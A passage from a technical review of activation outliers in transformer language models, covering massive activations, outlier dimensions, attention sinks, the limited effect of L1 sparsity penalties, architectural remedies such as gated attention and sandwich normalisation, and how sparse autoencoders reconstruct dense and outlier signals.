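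The standard model's top coordinate had a concentration of 1.01, which makes it an outlier dimension. The new architecture therefore had no start-token massive activation to remove or rebuild at that coordinate. Even the largest estimate in the table, 47, is far below the factor of about 1,000 that Sun and colleagues require of a massive activation. Vemula acknowledges that the magnitudes are modest and shrink towards the last layer.

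Vemula reports results at "matched" loss, but perplexity at 290 million parameters ranged from 55.4 to 57.7, a difference of about 0.04 in loss. The 160-million-parameter models reached a perplexity of about 41, much better than the larger ones, which is odd for models trained to convergence on the same text. Differences between the two sizes may therefore reflect training as much as scale.

Vemula also did not zero coordinate 22, which would have tested more directly whether the model relies on it. The practical test was to store the weights in fewer bits. Using eight bits did not raise perplexity, and using four raised it by about 1.3% in all four configurations. The best-known damage from activation outliers occurs when the activations are compressed, so similar results for compressed weights are not surprising.

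The experiment shows only that, in two small models, giving the answer its own stream did not keep an outlier out of that stream, and that limiting commitments did not help in one of them. Without any sparsity penalty, QK-normalisation reduced the ratio to about the same level as Ledger Residuals did, and it also lowered start-token concentration to 0.13. Testing whether L1 removes outliers would require applying it to the coordinates of an ordinary residual stream, preferably with several seeds and in a model that has massive activations without the penalty.

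### L1 penalties on feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers are the usual place to apply an L1 penalty during language-model training, because zeros there save computation. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters in this way. Their feed-forward blocks compute

h = ReLU(xW_g) ⊙ (xW_u)

y = hW_d

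where x is the normalised residual stream, h holds the hidden neurons' activations and y is the update that the block adds back. The penalty is proportional to the average of |h| over neurons, tokens and layers.

The penalty made h much sparser. A model with 1.5 billion parameters has 5,632 neurons in each block, and without the penalty an average of about 911 were active per token. With the penalty strength that Cetin and colleagues recommend, the average was below 30. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%, and in the 2-billion-parameter model it fell from 49.1% to 48.8%. Accuracy fell noticeably only when fewer than about 0.5% of neurons were active. Under the same penalty, larger models were sparser than smaller ones, with an average of 39 active neurons at 0.5 billion parameters and 24 at 2 billion.

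*Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) reports less encouraging results from adding only an L1 term to the loss. The penalty produced little sparsity and, at a given strength, reduced performance more than the paper's own method, which converts the model partway through training. The activation function may partly explain the weaker results, because the model was pre-trained with SiLU, a smooth function whose output, unlike ReLU's, is almost never exactly zero.

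Neither kind of result shows what happens in the residual stream. The main text of Cetin and colleagues' paper reports the number of active neurons but not the size of values in the stream, by coordinate or by token. There is also little reason to expect a penalty on h to remove outliers from y. Each active neuron adds its row of W_d to the stream, scaled by its activation, so a single neuron can write a massive activation if its activation or its output weight is large. Averaging over tokens also weakens the penalty on an activation that occurs only on the first of 2,048 tokens. The constant offset in an outlier dimension could come from the token embeddings or the attention blocks, which the penalty does not apply to.

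Some of the activity that survives the penalty may help produce massive activations. Cetin and colleagues found that the very first tokens of a text activate far more neurons than later ones, and that the number falls steeply as the text goes on. Even at the strongest penalty, when tokens activated fewer than one neuron on average, a small fraction still activated several hundred. Massive activations also favour the first token, and Mao and colleagues traced their appearance to the input of a particular feed-forward layer.

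Cetin and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to early tokens' lack of context, which gives the model more work to do. Their other findings support this. Few neurons activate on fragments of web addresses and contractions such as "couldn", where the next token is easy to predict, while many activate on words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". The number of active neurons also keeps falling over many positions, whereas a massive activation on the first token alone would affect only that position. A count of active neurons doesn't measure their size, so several hundred could be active on a token without adding any large value to the residual stream. Measuring the stream in these same models would show which explanation is right.

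### Sparse weights and the kurtosis problem

Sparsity in the weights constrains the residual stream more directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step they zeroed all but the largest entries of every weight matrix, gradually keeping fewer entries over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

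They did this to make the models easier to understand. With so few connections, each neuron can read from or write to only a few coordinates of the stream. For simple tasks such as closing a quotation mark correctly, the part of the model that performs the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. However, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

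The models also had mildly sparse activations. A function called AbsTopK kept the largest quarter of values, by magnitude, wherever a block reads from or writes to the residual stream, and at the neurons and attention channels inside the block. It did not apply to the stream itself, which can still be dense because it sums many sparse writes. Like TopK, AbsTopK keeps the largest values, so it does not remove outliers.

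Gao and colleagues used kurtosis to measure sparsity in the residual stream, because the stream's values are rarely exactly zero and counting nonzeros would not work. They found that kurtosis rose as the weights became sparser and took this as evidence that sparse weights naturally lead to sparse activations. This may well be right, but outliers also raise kurtosis, so the result is compatible with outliers that shrank, stayed the same size or grew.

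Weight sparsity makes this ambiguity worse. A neuron that can write to only a handful of coordinates cannot alone produce a dominant direction spread over thousands of them, so weight sparsity probably favours structure that lies along individual coordinates. Shifting a dominant direction towards individual coordinates would raise kurtosis even if the direction kept the same share of the variance.

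A large value can also come from an ordinary feature. In one of these models, coordinate 1249 represents how deeply a list is nested, with larger values for deeper nesting. Distinguishing such a coordinate from an outlier dimension or a massive activation requires knowing its average over tokens and the positions where it peaks. Other researchers could check both, because Gao and colleagues released the models' weights.

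### Attention sinks in sparse models

Anyone who ran that check would have to take the attention blocks into account. In many language models, attention heads send much of their attention to the first token whatever it is, a habit known as an attention sink. It tends to occur together with massive activations. For some of their models, Gao and colleagues gave each head an explicit alternative, a learned number b in the denominator of the attention weights:

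aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

Here sᵢ is the head's score for token i. In standard attention the weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still give weight to some tokens. With b in the denominator, the weights can all be close to zero. Gao and colleagues found that this made the attention circuits cleaner and had little effect on the loss.

In the list-nesting circuit, the sink acts as a threshold. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and writes the result, a measure of nesting depth, to coordinate 1249. A later head compares this depth with its sink. Outside nested lists, the scores are far below b and the head writes almost nothing, but inside them the scores are far above b and the head writes a signal that makes the model close two brackets.

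The explicit sink makes it harder to tell whether sparse weights remove outliers. If a model with both sparse weights and an explicit sink had no massive activations, either change could be responsible. Only models without the explicit sink would isolate the effect of sparse weights. The explicit sink may not remove outliers either. Vemula cites earlier work in which a fixed version, with exp(b) always equal to 1, eliminated attention sinks but left massive activations in place.

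Attention can also be sparse because most of its weights are exactly zero. Standard softmax never produces an exact zero, because exponentials are always positive. Clipped softmax makes exact zeros possible by stretching the weights slightly and then clipping them to the range from 0 to 1. According to Vemula's review of earlier work, clipped and gated forms of softmax reduce outliers enough for models to run with low-bit numbers. This is the clearest sign that some form of sparsity can accompany smaller outliers, although these methods change the attention function and involve no sparsity penalty. The explanation is related to why models form attention sinks, which the next section discusses.

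### When structure moves out of sight

Even where training does make a layer look sparse, the structure that disappeared from view may still be there. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, came across this while trying to make feed-forward neurons easier to interpret. They replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

which keeps a large value and suppresses smaller ones around it. Applied to (4, 0, 0, 0), it gives about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). Applied to (1, 1, 0, 0), it gives about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). A feature concentrated in one neuron therefore passes almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several neurons shrinks.

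With this change alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function restored normal performance in models of up to about 50 billion parameters. But LayerNorm also scales up activations that SoLU has suppressed. In the example, the two vectors become about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1), so their largest entries, which differed by a factor of ten before LayerNorm, differ by less than a factor of two after it. Spread-out features can therefore have small activations after SoLU and still influence the layer's output once LayerNorm has rescaled them.

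Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of this in a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand text examples by whether they fitted that description. The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. This would be expected if other features were passing through at low magnitude, but the check was informal and covered only one neuron, and the person sorting the examples knew which were which.

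The paper's main result also calls for caution. In blinded ratings, the share of neurons with an apparent meaning rose from about 35% to 60% in models of up to 40 layers, and from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. But the raters saw only the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, and the authors later wrote that they had become more pessimistic about this measure. A neuron can appear to have one meaning at its highest activations and still respond to many other things at lower ones, which is where the hidden features would be.

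The experiment studied features inside feed-forward layers and did not measure outliers in the stream. It is relevant here because someone looking for outliers could be misled in the same way if the normalisation layers that read the stream restore the effect of a structure that a penalty has shrunk.

Structure also persisted in an informal experiment that used distillation under an L1 penalty. A researcher took one feed-forward block from a two-layer language model trained on children's stories and trained a block with four times as many neurons to reproduce its output. The researcher applied the L1 penalty to the new block's activations, hoping to get the same function from sparse, readable neurons. The new neurons fell into two groups. About 29% had output directions that closely matched neurons in the original block, or roughly one copy per original neuron. These copies were active often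 and were no easier to interpret than the originals. The rest were sparse and more readable, but the copies contributed most to reproducing the original block's output.

The activation function mattered here too. The copies were a minority of the neurons with ReLU but about 70% with GELU, where the other neurons were almost inactive. Raising the penalty shifted more of the computation to the sparse neurons, until neurons began to die and the error rose again. In a separate, equally informal trial on a four-layer model, the copies nearly vanished at higher penalties, so they may result more from weak penalties than from distillation itself. The experimenters measured the similarity and activity of neurons, but not outliers in the residual stream.

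## Why do the outliers exist, and which changes do remove them?

Massive activations exist largely because attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing to add must still attend to something. Massive activations turn the first token into one that the head can attend to with little effect. Models trained with another way to switch heads off, or with a normalisation layer that limits each block's output, mostly don't form massive activations. Outlier dimensions seem to have other causes, and they remain after several of the changes that remove massive activations.

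### How a massive activation produces an attention sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed the process through Llama and Qwen models. (Their lead author is a different Sun from the one who named massive activations in 2024.)

The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the early layers this map turns the token's vector towards one direction, whatever the token is. Of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary, 99.65% produce massive activations when they come first but rarely do elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can produce massive activations in the same way, because in many early heads they attend mostly to themselves.

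An early feed-forward block then writes the massive activation. In Llama models this block computes

W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where x is the normalised input. For these tokens SiLU returns almost exactly its input, so each output coordinate is a sum of products of two linear functions of x. In the few coordinates that become massive, a single unit-length direction s dominates the sum, and the output is approximately

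κ (s·x)² = κ d cos²θ

Here κ is a gain that depends on the weights and θ is the angle between x and s. The equality holds because normalisation gives x a length of √d. Doubling the cosine quadruples the output. The affected coordinates have unusually large gains and share almost the same s, so they become massive together and in a fixed ratio. Mao and colleagues derive a similar quadratic form for the single input coordinate they found controls massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the abrupt onset to one layer.

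The values that later blocks add to these coordinates are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the massive activation persists until a block near the end adds a value of similar size and opposite sign.

Every block normalises a token's vector before processing it. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest values in tokens with massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507, according to Sun and colleagues, while a typical value is around 0.2. The whole vector has a length of about 2,970, which RMSNorm shrinks to 64 before applying its learned scales. The two large values become 55 and −32, and the typical value becomes 0.004. This erases nearly everything specific to the token, so all these tokens enter the attention block as almost the same vector.

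An attention head computes a token's key as a linear function of that vector, so the key is nearly constant too. The head compares other tokens' queries with this key, and it can learn queries that match it better than they match ordinary keys. Its attention then goes to the first token by default. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* notes that the value vectors of sink tokens are also small, so attending to them adds little. Sun and colleagues found that this contribution is almost identical from one token to the next, much like a constant bias.

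*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two heads from earlier work that show what the default is for. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another in Llama 2-7B attends to varied tokens in computer code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia text.

### What a trained model loses without them

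Sun and colleagues tested whether models rely on massive activations by changing them in the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the model run as usual. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
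| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average values | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The perplexities are for WikiText, and the accuracies are averages over five multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score about 40%. Zeroing at most four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B therefore ruined its performance, while zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Fixing the massive activations at their average values also did no harm, so the model needs them but doesn't use them to carry information about the text.

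The zeroing experiment shows that a finished model depends on its massive activations. It can't show that a model has to develop them, because every later layer learned its weights with those activations present. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) points out that interventions of this kind also change the direction of the token's vector, not just its length. Once the constant key is gone, the heads that relied on it have to send their attention elsewhere.

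### The case that they serve a function

One argument is that sinks keep tokens distinct. Attention replaces each token's information with a weighted average over other tokens, so after many layers the tokens could all look alike. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites Barbero and colleagues' (2025) argument that attending to the first token limits this over-mixing. This is a reason to have sinks, but it doesn't explain why they should need values in the thousands.

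Chen and colleagues offer a reason for the size, which lies in the backward pass, where training works out how to change the weights. If token t gives token s the attention weight a_ts, the gradient reaching the value vector of s is

Σₜ a_ts gₜ

where gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t. A sink therefore collects gradients from almost every later token. In models from 0.1 to 9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the gradient at the first token's normalised attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

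Normalisation can offset this. In the backward pass through RMSNorm, the bound on a token's gradient is inversely proportional to the root mean square of its vector. For the LLaMA2-7B token above, the root mean square is about 46. If it is 0.5 for an ordinary token, the massive activations weaken the gradient by a factor of about 90, close to the excess that Chen and colleagues measured. Their size does almost no harm in the forward pass, because each block receives only the normalised vector.

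Chen and colleagues tested a prediction of this account by weakening the gradients on the value path during training. Massive activations shrank while attention sinks remained. The same happened when they altered only the backward pass, which is a more convincing test because it leaves the forward computation unchanged. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a compatible result in Pythia-410M, where gating the output of attention reduced both the excess gradient and the massive activations.

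The gradient argument explains why the sink token's vector should be large, but not why a few coordinates should carry most of its length. In a model with 51 million parameters, McClendon and colleagues zeroed the token's large coordinates one at a time. The gradient followed the root mean square of the whole vector, which changed by only about 5% when they removed the largest coordinate. The argument is also hard to reconcile with an experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who computed the loss only at positions beyond 1,024. The share of heads with an attention sink fell from 46% to 13%. The largest activation should have fallen too if sinks alone determined its size, but it rose from 3,818 to 38,470.

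Ran-Milo proves that some tasks require a sink. In his task, a model reads a sequence containing one trigger token. At the trigger it must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, and everywhere else it must output zero. If a one-layer softmax model puts some attention on an ordinary token where the output should be zero, it can avoid an error only if its value map sends that token to nearly zero. But then the token also contributes almost nothing to the average at the trigger. So wherever the output should be zero, the model must put nearly all its attention on the first token, which has no content to average. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position.

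ReLU attention, whose weights needn't sum to 1, solves the same task with no attention on the first token, so the theorem is specific to softmax. The theorem also doesn't require a massive activation, because the first token in this task differs from the others only by an indicator with the value 1.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* claims more broadly that outliers, including outlier dimensions, let a model adjust the size of its other values. Suppose 4,095 coordinates have magnitude 1 and one has magnitude 64. The large one raises the root mean square from 1 to 1.41, so RMSNorm shrinks all the others to 0.71. The large value comes out at 45, but the model can suppress it with the learned scale that follows. In one of the paper's models, that scale was as low as 0.004 for the outlier dimension and close to 1 for most others, which would reduce the 45 to about 0.2. A coordinate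 that the model makes large and then suppresses probably matters because of its effect on the normalisation.

### The case that they are an artifact

The opposing view is that models need massive activations only because of the transformer's design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. Their baseline had a perplexity of 10.1, a largest activation of 3,818 and attention sinks in 46% of heads.

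Adding a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, an arrangement called sandwich normalisation, reduced the largest activation to 520. Also replacing the normalisation at the block's input with one on the queries and keys alone reduced it to 92. Perplexity was slightly better than the baseline in both cases, and more than 40% of heads still had a sink, so a model can have sinks without massive activations.

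A model can also do without both attention sinks and very large activations. Gated attention multiplies the output of attention by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. With one gate per channel, 4.5% of heads had a sink, the largest activation was 202, and perplexity was 10.0. The gate has to respond to the input. With a gate that was the same for every token, the largest activation was still 1,922 and the sinks were nearly unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink itself acts as a makeshift gate.

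Their other ablations suggest that the exact size of a massive activation matters little. Training on twice as many tokens improved perplexity to 9.5 and raised the share of sink heads to 63%, while the largest activation halved to 1,848. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275 and perplexity got slightly worse. Gu and colleagues (2025), as McClendon and colleagues summarise them, likewise treat the sink as a place for surplus attention that contributes nothing to the values. Sinks disappear when sigmoid attention, which has no sum-to-one constraint, replaces softmax.

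The evidence conflicts most on DynamicTanh, which replaces normalisation with the function γ·tanh(αx) + β, applied to each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can no longer shrink the others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter model, found a largest activation of 153 and no loss of quality. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, with a 2-billion-parameter model, found a largest activation of 73 but a loss 0.259 higher than the baseline's, which is a severe penalty. Learning rates may explain part of the difference. The smaller model trained stably with DynamicTanh only at a learning rate of 0.0005, while its baseline used 0.0043. The 7-billion-parameter baseline used 0.0003, so needing a low learning rate would have put DynamicTanh at less of a disadvantage there. Neither group has replicated the other's result.

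The two positions on massive activations are closer than they sound. Attention heads need some way to contribute nothing, and in a softmax transformer without gates, the attention sink provides one. That need is functional, but meeting it with activations in the thousands appears to be a consequence of the design, since several other designs meet it without them and predict text equally well. Whether outlier dimensions are functional or a consequence of the design is a more open question.

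### Why outlier dimensions are a separate problem

Some released models have outlier dimensions but no massive activations. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, which calls outlier dimensions residual sinks, examined two such models. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and its largest activation is only 38.5, but coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than the rest. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has learned attention sinks separate from the text's tokens, also has outlier dimensions without massive activations. The need for an attention sink therefore can't be what maintains the outlier dimensions in these models.

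Macocco and colleagues found that many models use outlier dimensions in the last layer to favour common words. To score a next token, a model multiplies its final vector by that token's row in the output matrix. An outlier dimension is large on most inputs, so it raises the score of every token whose row has a large entry of the same sign in that dimension. In most models, these entries vary with the token's frequency. Setting all 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B to zero reduced its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and increased the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. With only those 36 dimensions kept, it predicted 195 different tokens, and "the" accounted for 15,272 of 50,000 predictions. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points in any model.

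Guessing common words is a sensible fallback, and the other dimensions can outweigh it when the context calls for a rare word. But this does not explain outlier dimensions in general. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Most of the last layer's outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, and the dimensions that are outliers there presumably do something else, such as the rescaling described above.

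The alignment of the large values with single coordinates needs a separate explanation, because the blocks read and write the residual stream through matrices, which could just as well use any rotated set of axes. According to McClendon and colleagues, Elhage and others (2023) ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision as causes, and attributed the alignment to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam divides the update for each weight by a running measure of the size of that weight's own gradients. On the first step this makes every nonzero update the same size, so a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) produces a step along (1, 1), while a gradient of (1, 0) produces a step along (1, 0). Plain gradient descent would follow the gradient in both cases. Adam therefore treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, which can lead the large values to align with them.

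McClendon and colleagues found further evidence for the optimiser's role in Pythia-410M, this time for massive activations. They compared the gradient that keeps the large coordinates large with the weight decay that shrinks them. The raw gradient was about a hundred times too weak to offset the decay, but it was strong enough after Adam's rescaling, which amplifies small but persistent gradients. Chance seems to determine which coordinates become massive, since three training runs with different random seeds had none of their top three coordinates in common.

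Adam can't be the whole explanation, because *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reduced outlier dimensions by changing the architecture while still training with Adam. The paper reports that He and colleagues (2024) attribute these dimensions to normalisation. The two accounts may explain different things. An optimiser that favours the coordinate axes can explain why a large value sits on one coordinate, while normalisation can explain why a large value is useful.

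### What each remedy removes

The table compares changes to the architecture for which the sizes are known. The results at 7 billion parameters (7B) come from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, and those at 2 billion (2B) from *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. The 7B loss changes are calculated from rounded perplexities, so differences of 0.01 mean little.

| Change | Mainly reduces | Largest activation | Change in loss | Model |
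|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention, per channel | Sinks and massive activations | 3,818 → 202 | −0.01 | 7B |
| Gated attention | Sinks and massive activations | 6,000 → 2,800 | −0.007 | 2B |
| Sandwich normalisation | Massive activations | 3,818 → 520 | −0.03 | 7B |
| Sandwich normalisation, queries and keys | Massive activations | 3,818 → 92 | −0.01 | 7B |
| Sigmoid in place of SiLU in feed-forward gates | Values that feed-forward blocks write | 6,000 → 1,300 | +0.011 | 2B |
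| Capping activations at 1,000 | Anything above the cap | 6,000 → 1,000 | +0.006 | 2B |
| PreAffine, added to gated attention | Outlier dimensions | 2,800 → 640 | −0.003 | 2B |
| GatedNorm, added to gated attention | Outlier dimensions | 2,800 → 430 | −0.006 | 2B |

The two results for gated attention differ considerably. The 2,800 left in the smaller model seems to belong mainly to outlier dimensions, which PreAffine and GatedNorm address but gates on attention don't. PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned number just before RMSNorm, so the large value can occur inside the normalisation and not in the residual stream. GatedNorm multiplies each normalised coordinate by an input-dependent gate, which gives the model a direct way to rescale.

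PreAffine and GatedNorm have also had the largest controlled test, in a model with 24.6 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. PreAffine reduced the model's largest activation from 1,960 to 988. GatedNorm removed the persistent outlier dimension and raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8. Gates and learned sinks also seem to work in released models (Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS, respectively), but neither model has a matched version without them for comparison.

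Adding biases to attention can have the same effect, depending on the type of bias. Sun and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 model one extra key and one extra value, both learned and unconnected to any token. Most of the attention went to these, massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as before. Adding a learned sink token at the start of the text didn't work. That token still passes through the residual stream and normalisation, so it presumably needs a massive activation to obtain a constant key, just as an ordinary first token does. (Vemula's separate answer stream also failed to keep an outlier out.)

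Softmax-1 is the most puzzling case. It adds 1 to the denominator of the attention weights, which is equivalent to adding an extra key and value fixed at zero. This removes the sink but leaves the massive activations, as Vemula noted, and Sun and colleagues also found them in their GPT-2 version. If massive activations existed only to support sinks, they should have disappeared too. One possible reason they remain is that a key fixed at zero scores zero for every query, while a learned key can score high for some queries and low for others.

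Changes to the optimiser are harder to compare. McClendon and colleagues report that Park and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with an optimiser chosen not to favour the coordinate axes, and that the model lacked the usual outliers. Such an optimiser removes the reason to put a large value on one coordinate, but the model could still have a dominant direction spread over many coordinates, which kurtosis and the largest activation would not detect. Weight decay changes only the size of massive activations. In McClendon and colleagues' small models, the peak size during training was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight-decay strength, so quadrupling the strength would roughly halve the peak.

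Among the penalties added to the training loss, the fourth-power penalty of Liang and colleagues has the best reported result, keeping peaks near 20. It applies to any large value, whatever the cause.

### Why an ordinary sparsity penalty does less

Gates and learned biases make massive activations unnecessary, sandwich normalisation limits what a block can write, and the fourth-power penalty raises the loss so much for extreme values that the model must work without them. An L1 penalty on the residual stream does none of these things. Attention heads still need a default token, a rare spike adds little to the penalty, and removing the spike without a substitute can severely damage the model. Gated attention is such a substitute. With it, capping the residual stream at 10 raised the 2-billion-parameter model's loss by only 0.003, whereas without it even a cap of 100 had made training diverge.

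If the penalty applied to the normalised vector instead, it would favour massive activations, because the tokens that have them are already the sparsest in the text by L1 norm. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the normalised first token has two large entries and thousands of tiny ones, and its L1 norm is a little over 100, compared with about 3,300 for an ordinary token with normally distributed entries.

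Outliers can still form in other parts of the model when only the neurons inside feed-forward blocks are penalised. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with no feed-forward blocks, and it still had a largest activation of 637 and an attention sink in 74% of its heads. Its massive activations built up gradually over many attention layers.

Unlike an L1 penalty on activations, sparsity in the attention weights can remove the need for a sink, because it lets a head give every token a weight of zero. Suppose a head has nothing to add and 1,000 tokens to choose from. With ordinary softmax, the sink must outscore the other tokens by about 14 to reduce their combined weight to 0.001, and widening the gap always brings the head closer to adding nothing. Clipped softmax might turn each weight w into 1.03w − 0.03 and replace negative results with zero. If the head then attends equally to all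 1,000 tokens, each weight of 0.001 becomes exactly zero, and the head adds nothing without a sink. ReLU attention also allows all the weights to be zero, because it drops the requirement that they sum to one.

This explanation is weaker for outlier dimensions. A constant offset adds to the L1 penalty on every token, and the results with PreAffine suggest that a model can move the offset into its weights without increasing its loss. An L1 penalty might therefore remove outlier dimensions, but not massive activations, in a model that has such weights. Nobody appears to have tried this. A model with both gated attention and PreAffine would be a good test, because it would need neither kind of outlier and the penalty would only have to remove small remnants of them.

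## How does a sparse autoencoder represent an outlier?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to reconstruct the language model's outliers, and how it does so depends mostly on how often each one occurs. The SAE's bias can absorb the constant offset of an outlier dimension. A signal that varies on most tokens usually takes two latents that point in opposite directions. A massive activation is rare and looks much the same each time, so one latent should be enough. But SAEs that limit only the number of active latents often divide the dominant direction among several dozen latents, called tiles, most of which point only slightly towards it.

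### Large values and frequent values

Researchers call a latent dense if it is active on more than about 10% of tokens. Being dense is different from being an outlier, which depends on how large a value is rather than how often it occurs. If texts are 128 tokens long, a latent that reconstructs the massive activation on each first token is active on less than 1% of tokens, though its value may be in the thousands. A latent that is active on every second token is dense but may never have a large value.

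Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, sorted the dense latents of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B by what their activity tracks. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, and had about 16,000 latents per layer.

Many of these dense latents need not involve unusually large values. Some track position, such as the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. A model can use this information on every token, for example to judge when a full stop is due, so we would expect these latents to be active often. In the last layer, other dense latents raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. The latent for R is active on 16% of tokens, and latents of this type make up a fifth of all dense latents in that layer.

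Two other groups of latents are frequently active and also reconstruct a large signal. One group lies in directions that contribute almost nothing when the output matrix turns the final vector into token scores. These directions hold a substantial part of the residual stream's length, and the latents aligned with them make up 40% of the dense latents in the last layer. The activity of one pair of these latents closely follows the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that removing the pair's signal lowered the entropy, but by much less when they held RMSNorm's scaling factor fixed. The model therefore seems to use this signal to rescale the rest of the residual stream, and *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* attributes the same function to outlier dimensions.

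The other group is a single pair of latents that reconstructs the dominant direction, PC1, with a cosine similarity to PC1 above 0.75. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove such latents or produce many more. The remaining dense latents aligned only weakly with any of the top five principal components, so most dense latents in Gemma 2 2B represent little of its dominant direction.

Some of the most frequently active latents point along or directly against the SAE's bias, which adds a constant offset. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues don't explain this, but such a latent could adjust the offset's size from token to token, which the bias alone can't do. More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained.

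### Are dense latents artifacts of training?

A sparsity penalty is meant to make latents activate rarely, so a latent that is active on a third of all tokens looks like a failure. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues write that it had been unclear whether such dense latents reflected something in the model or were a by-product of SAE training. Some researchers had added an extra penalty to the loss to remove them.

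To test this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They zeroed the part of the activations that lay in the subspace spanned by the SAE's dense latents (all linear combinations of their directions), then trained a new SAE on what remained. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the same number of non-dense latents.

The new SAE, trained with the dense latents' subspace removed, had far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the sparser latents' subspace instead left many dense latents in place. This suggests that dense latents depend on the data and aren't just a product of SAE training. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents, which levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

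This is good evidence against the idea that optimisation alone creates dense latents. The signal these latents reconstruct is in the model's activations, so a penalty that removes the latents doesn't remove the signal. The SAE has to reconstruct it with other latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

The experiment doesn't show that each dense latent is a feature of the model, although the paper's title might suggest it. A subspace of several dimensions has many possible sets of axes. Dense latents are often active together, so training for sparsity does little to make the SAE learn the model's own axes rather than mixtures of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that some dense latents are noisy combinations of sparse features.

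The comparison matched the number of latents but, as far as the paper reports, not the amount of variance removed. If the dense subspace held much more variance than the other one, the effect could depend partly on the amount of variance removed and not only on frequency. The experiment also covers just one layer, and the last layer is unusual because it has more dense latents and is the only layer where the letter latents are dense.

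### Why one line takes two latents

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. For each latent i, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues compute

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e is a latent's row in the encoder and d its column in the decoder. If two latents are exact opposites, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the SAEs contained no such duplicates. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and for both Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2.

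Such a pair uses two dictionary entries for a single line. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the L1 objective is enough to produce this. He considers the simplest possible data, a single number x per token. The SAE reconstructs it as a bias b plus or minus some nonnegative latents, and it minimises the average of

(x̂ − x)² + 2λ · Σz

When λ is very small, the SAE should reconstruct x almost exactly, using the smallest latent values that allow it.

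A single latent that points upwards can only add to the bias b. To reconstruct every value of x, b has to equal the lowest value, and the latent adds the difference, x − b. With a second latent that points downwards, b can have any value, and the total latent value on each token is the distance |x − b|. The average distance is smallest when b is the median of x. The table compares the two arrangements for two invented signals.

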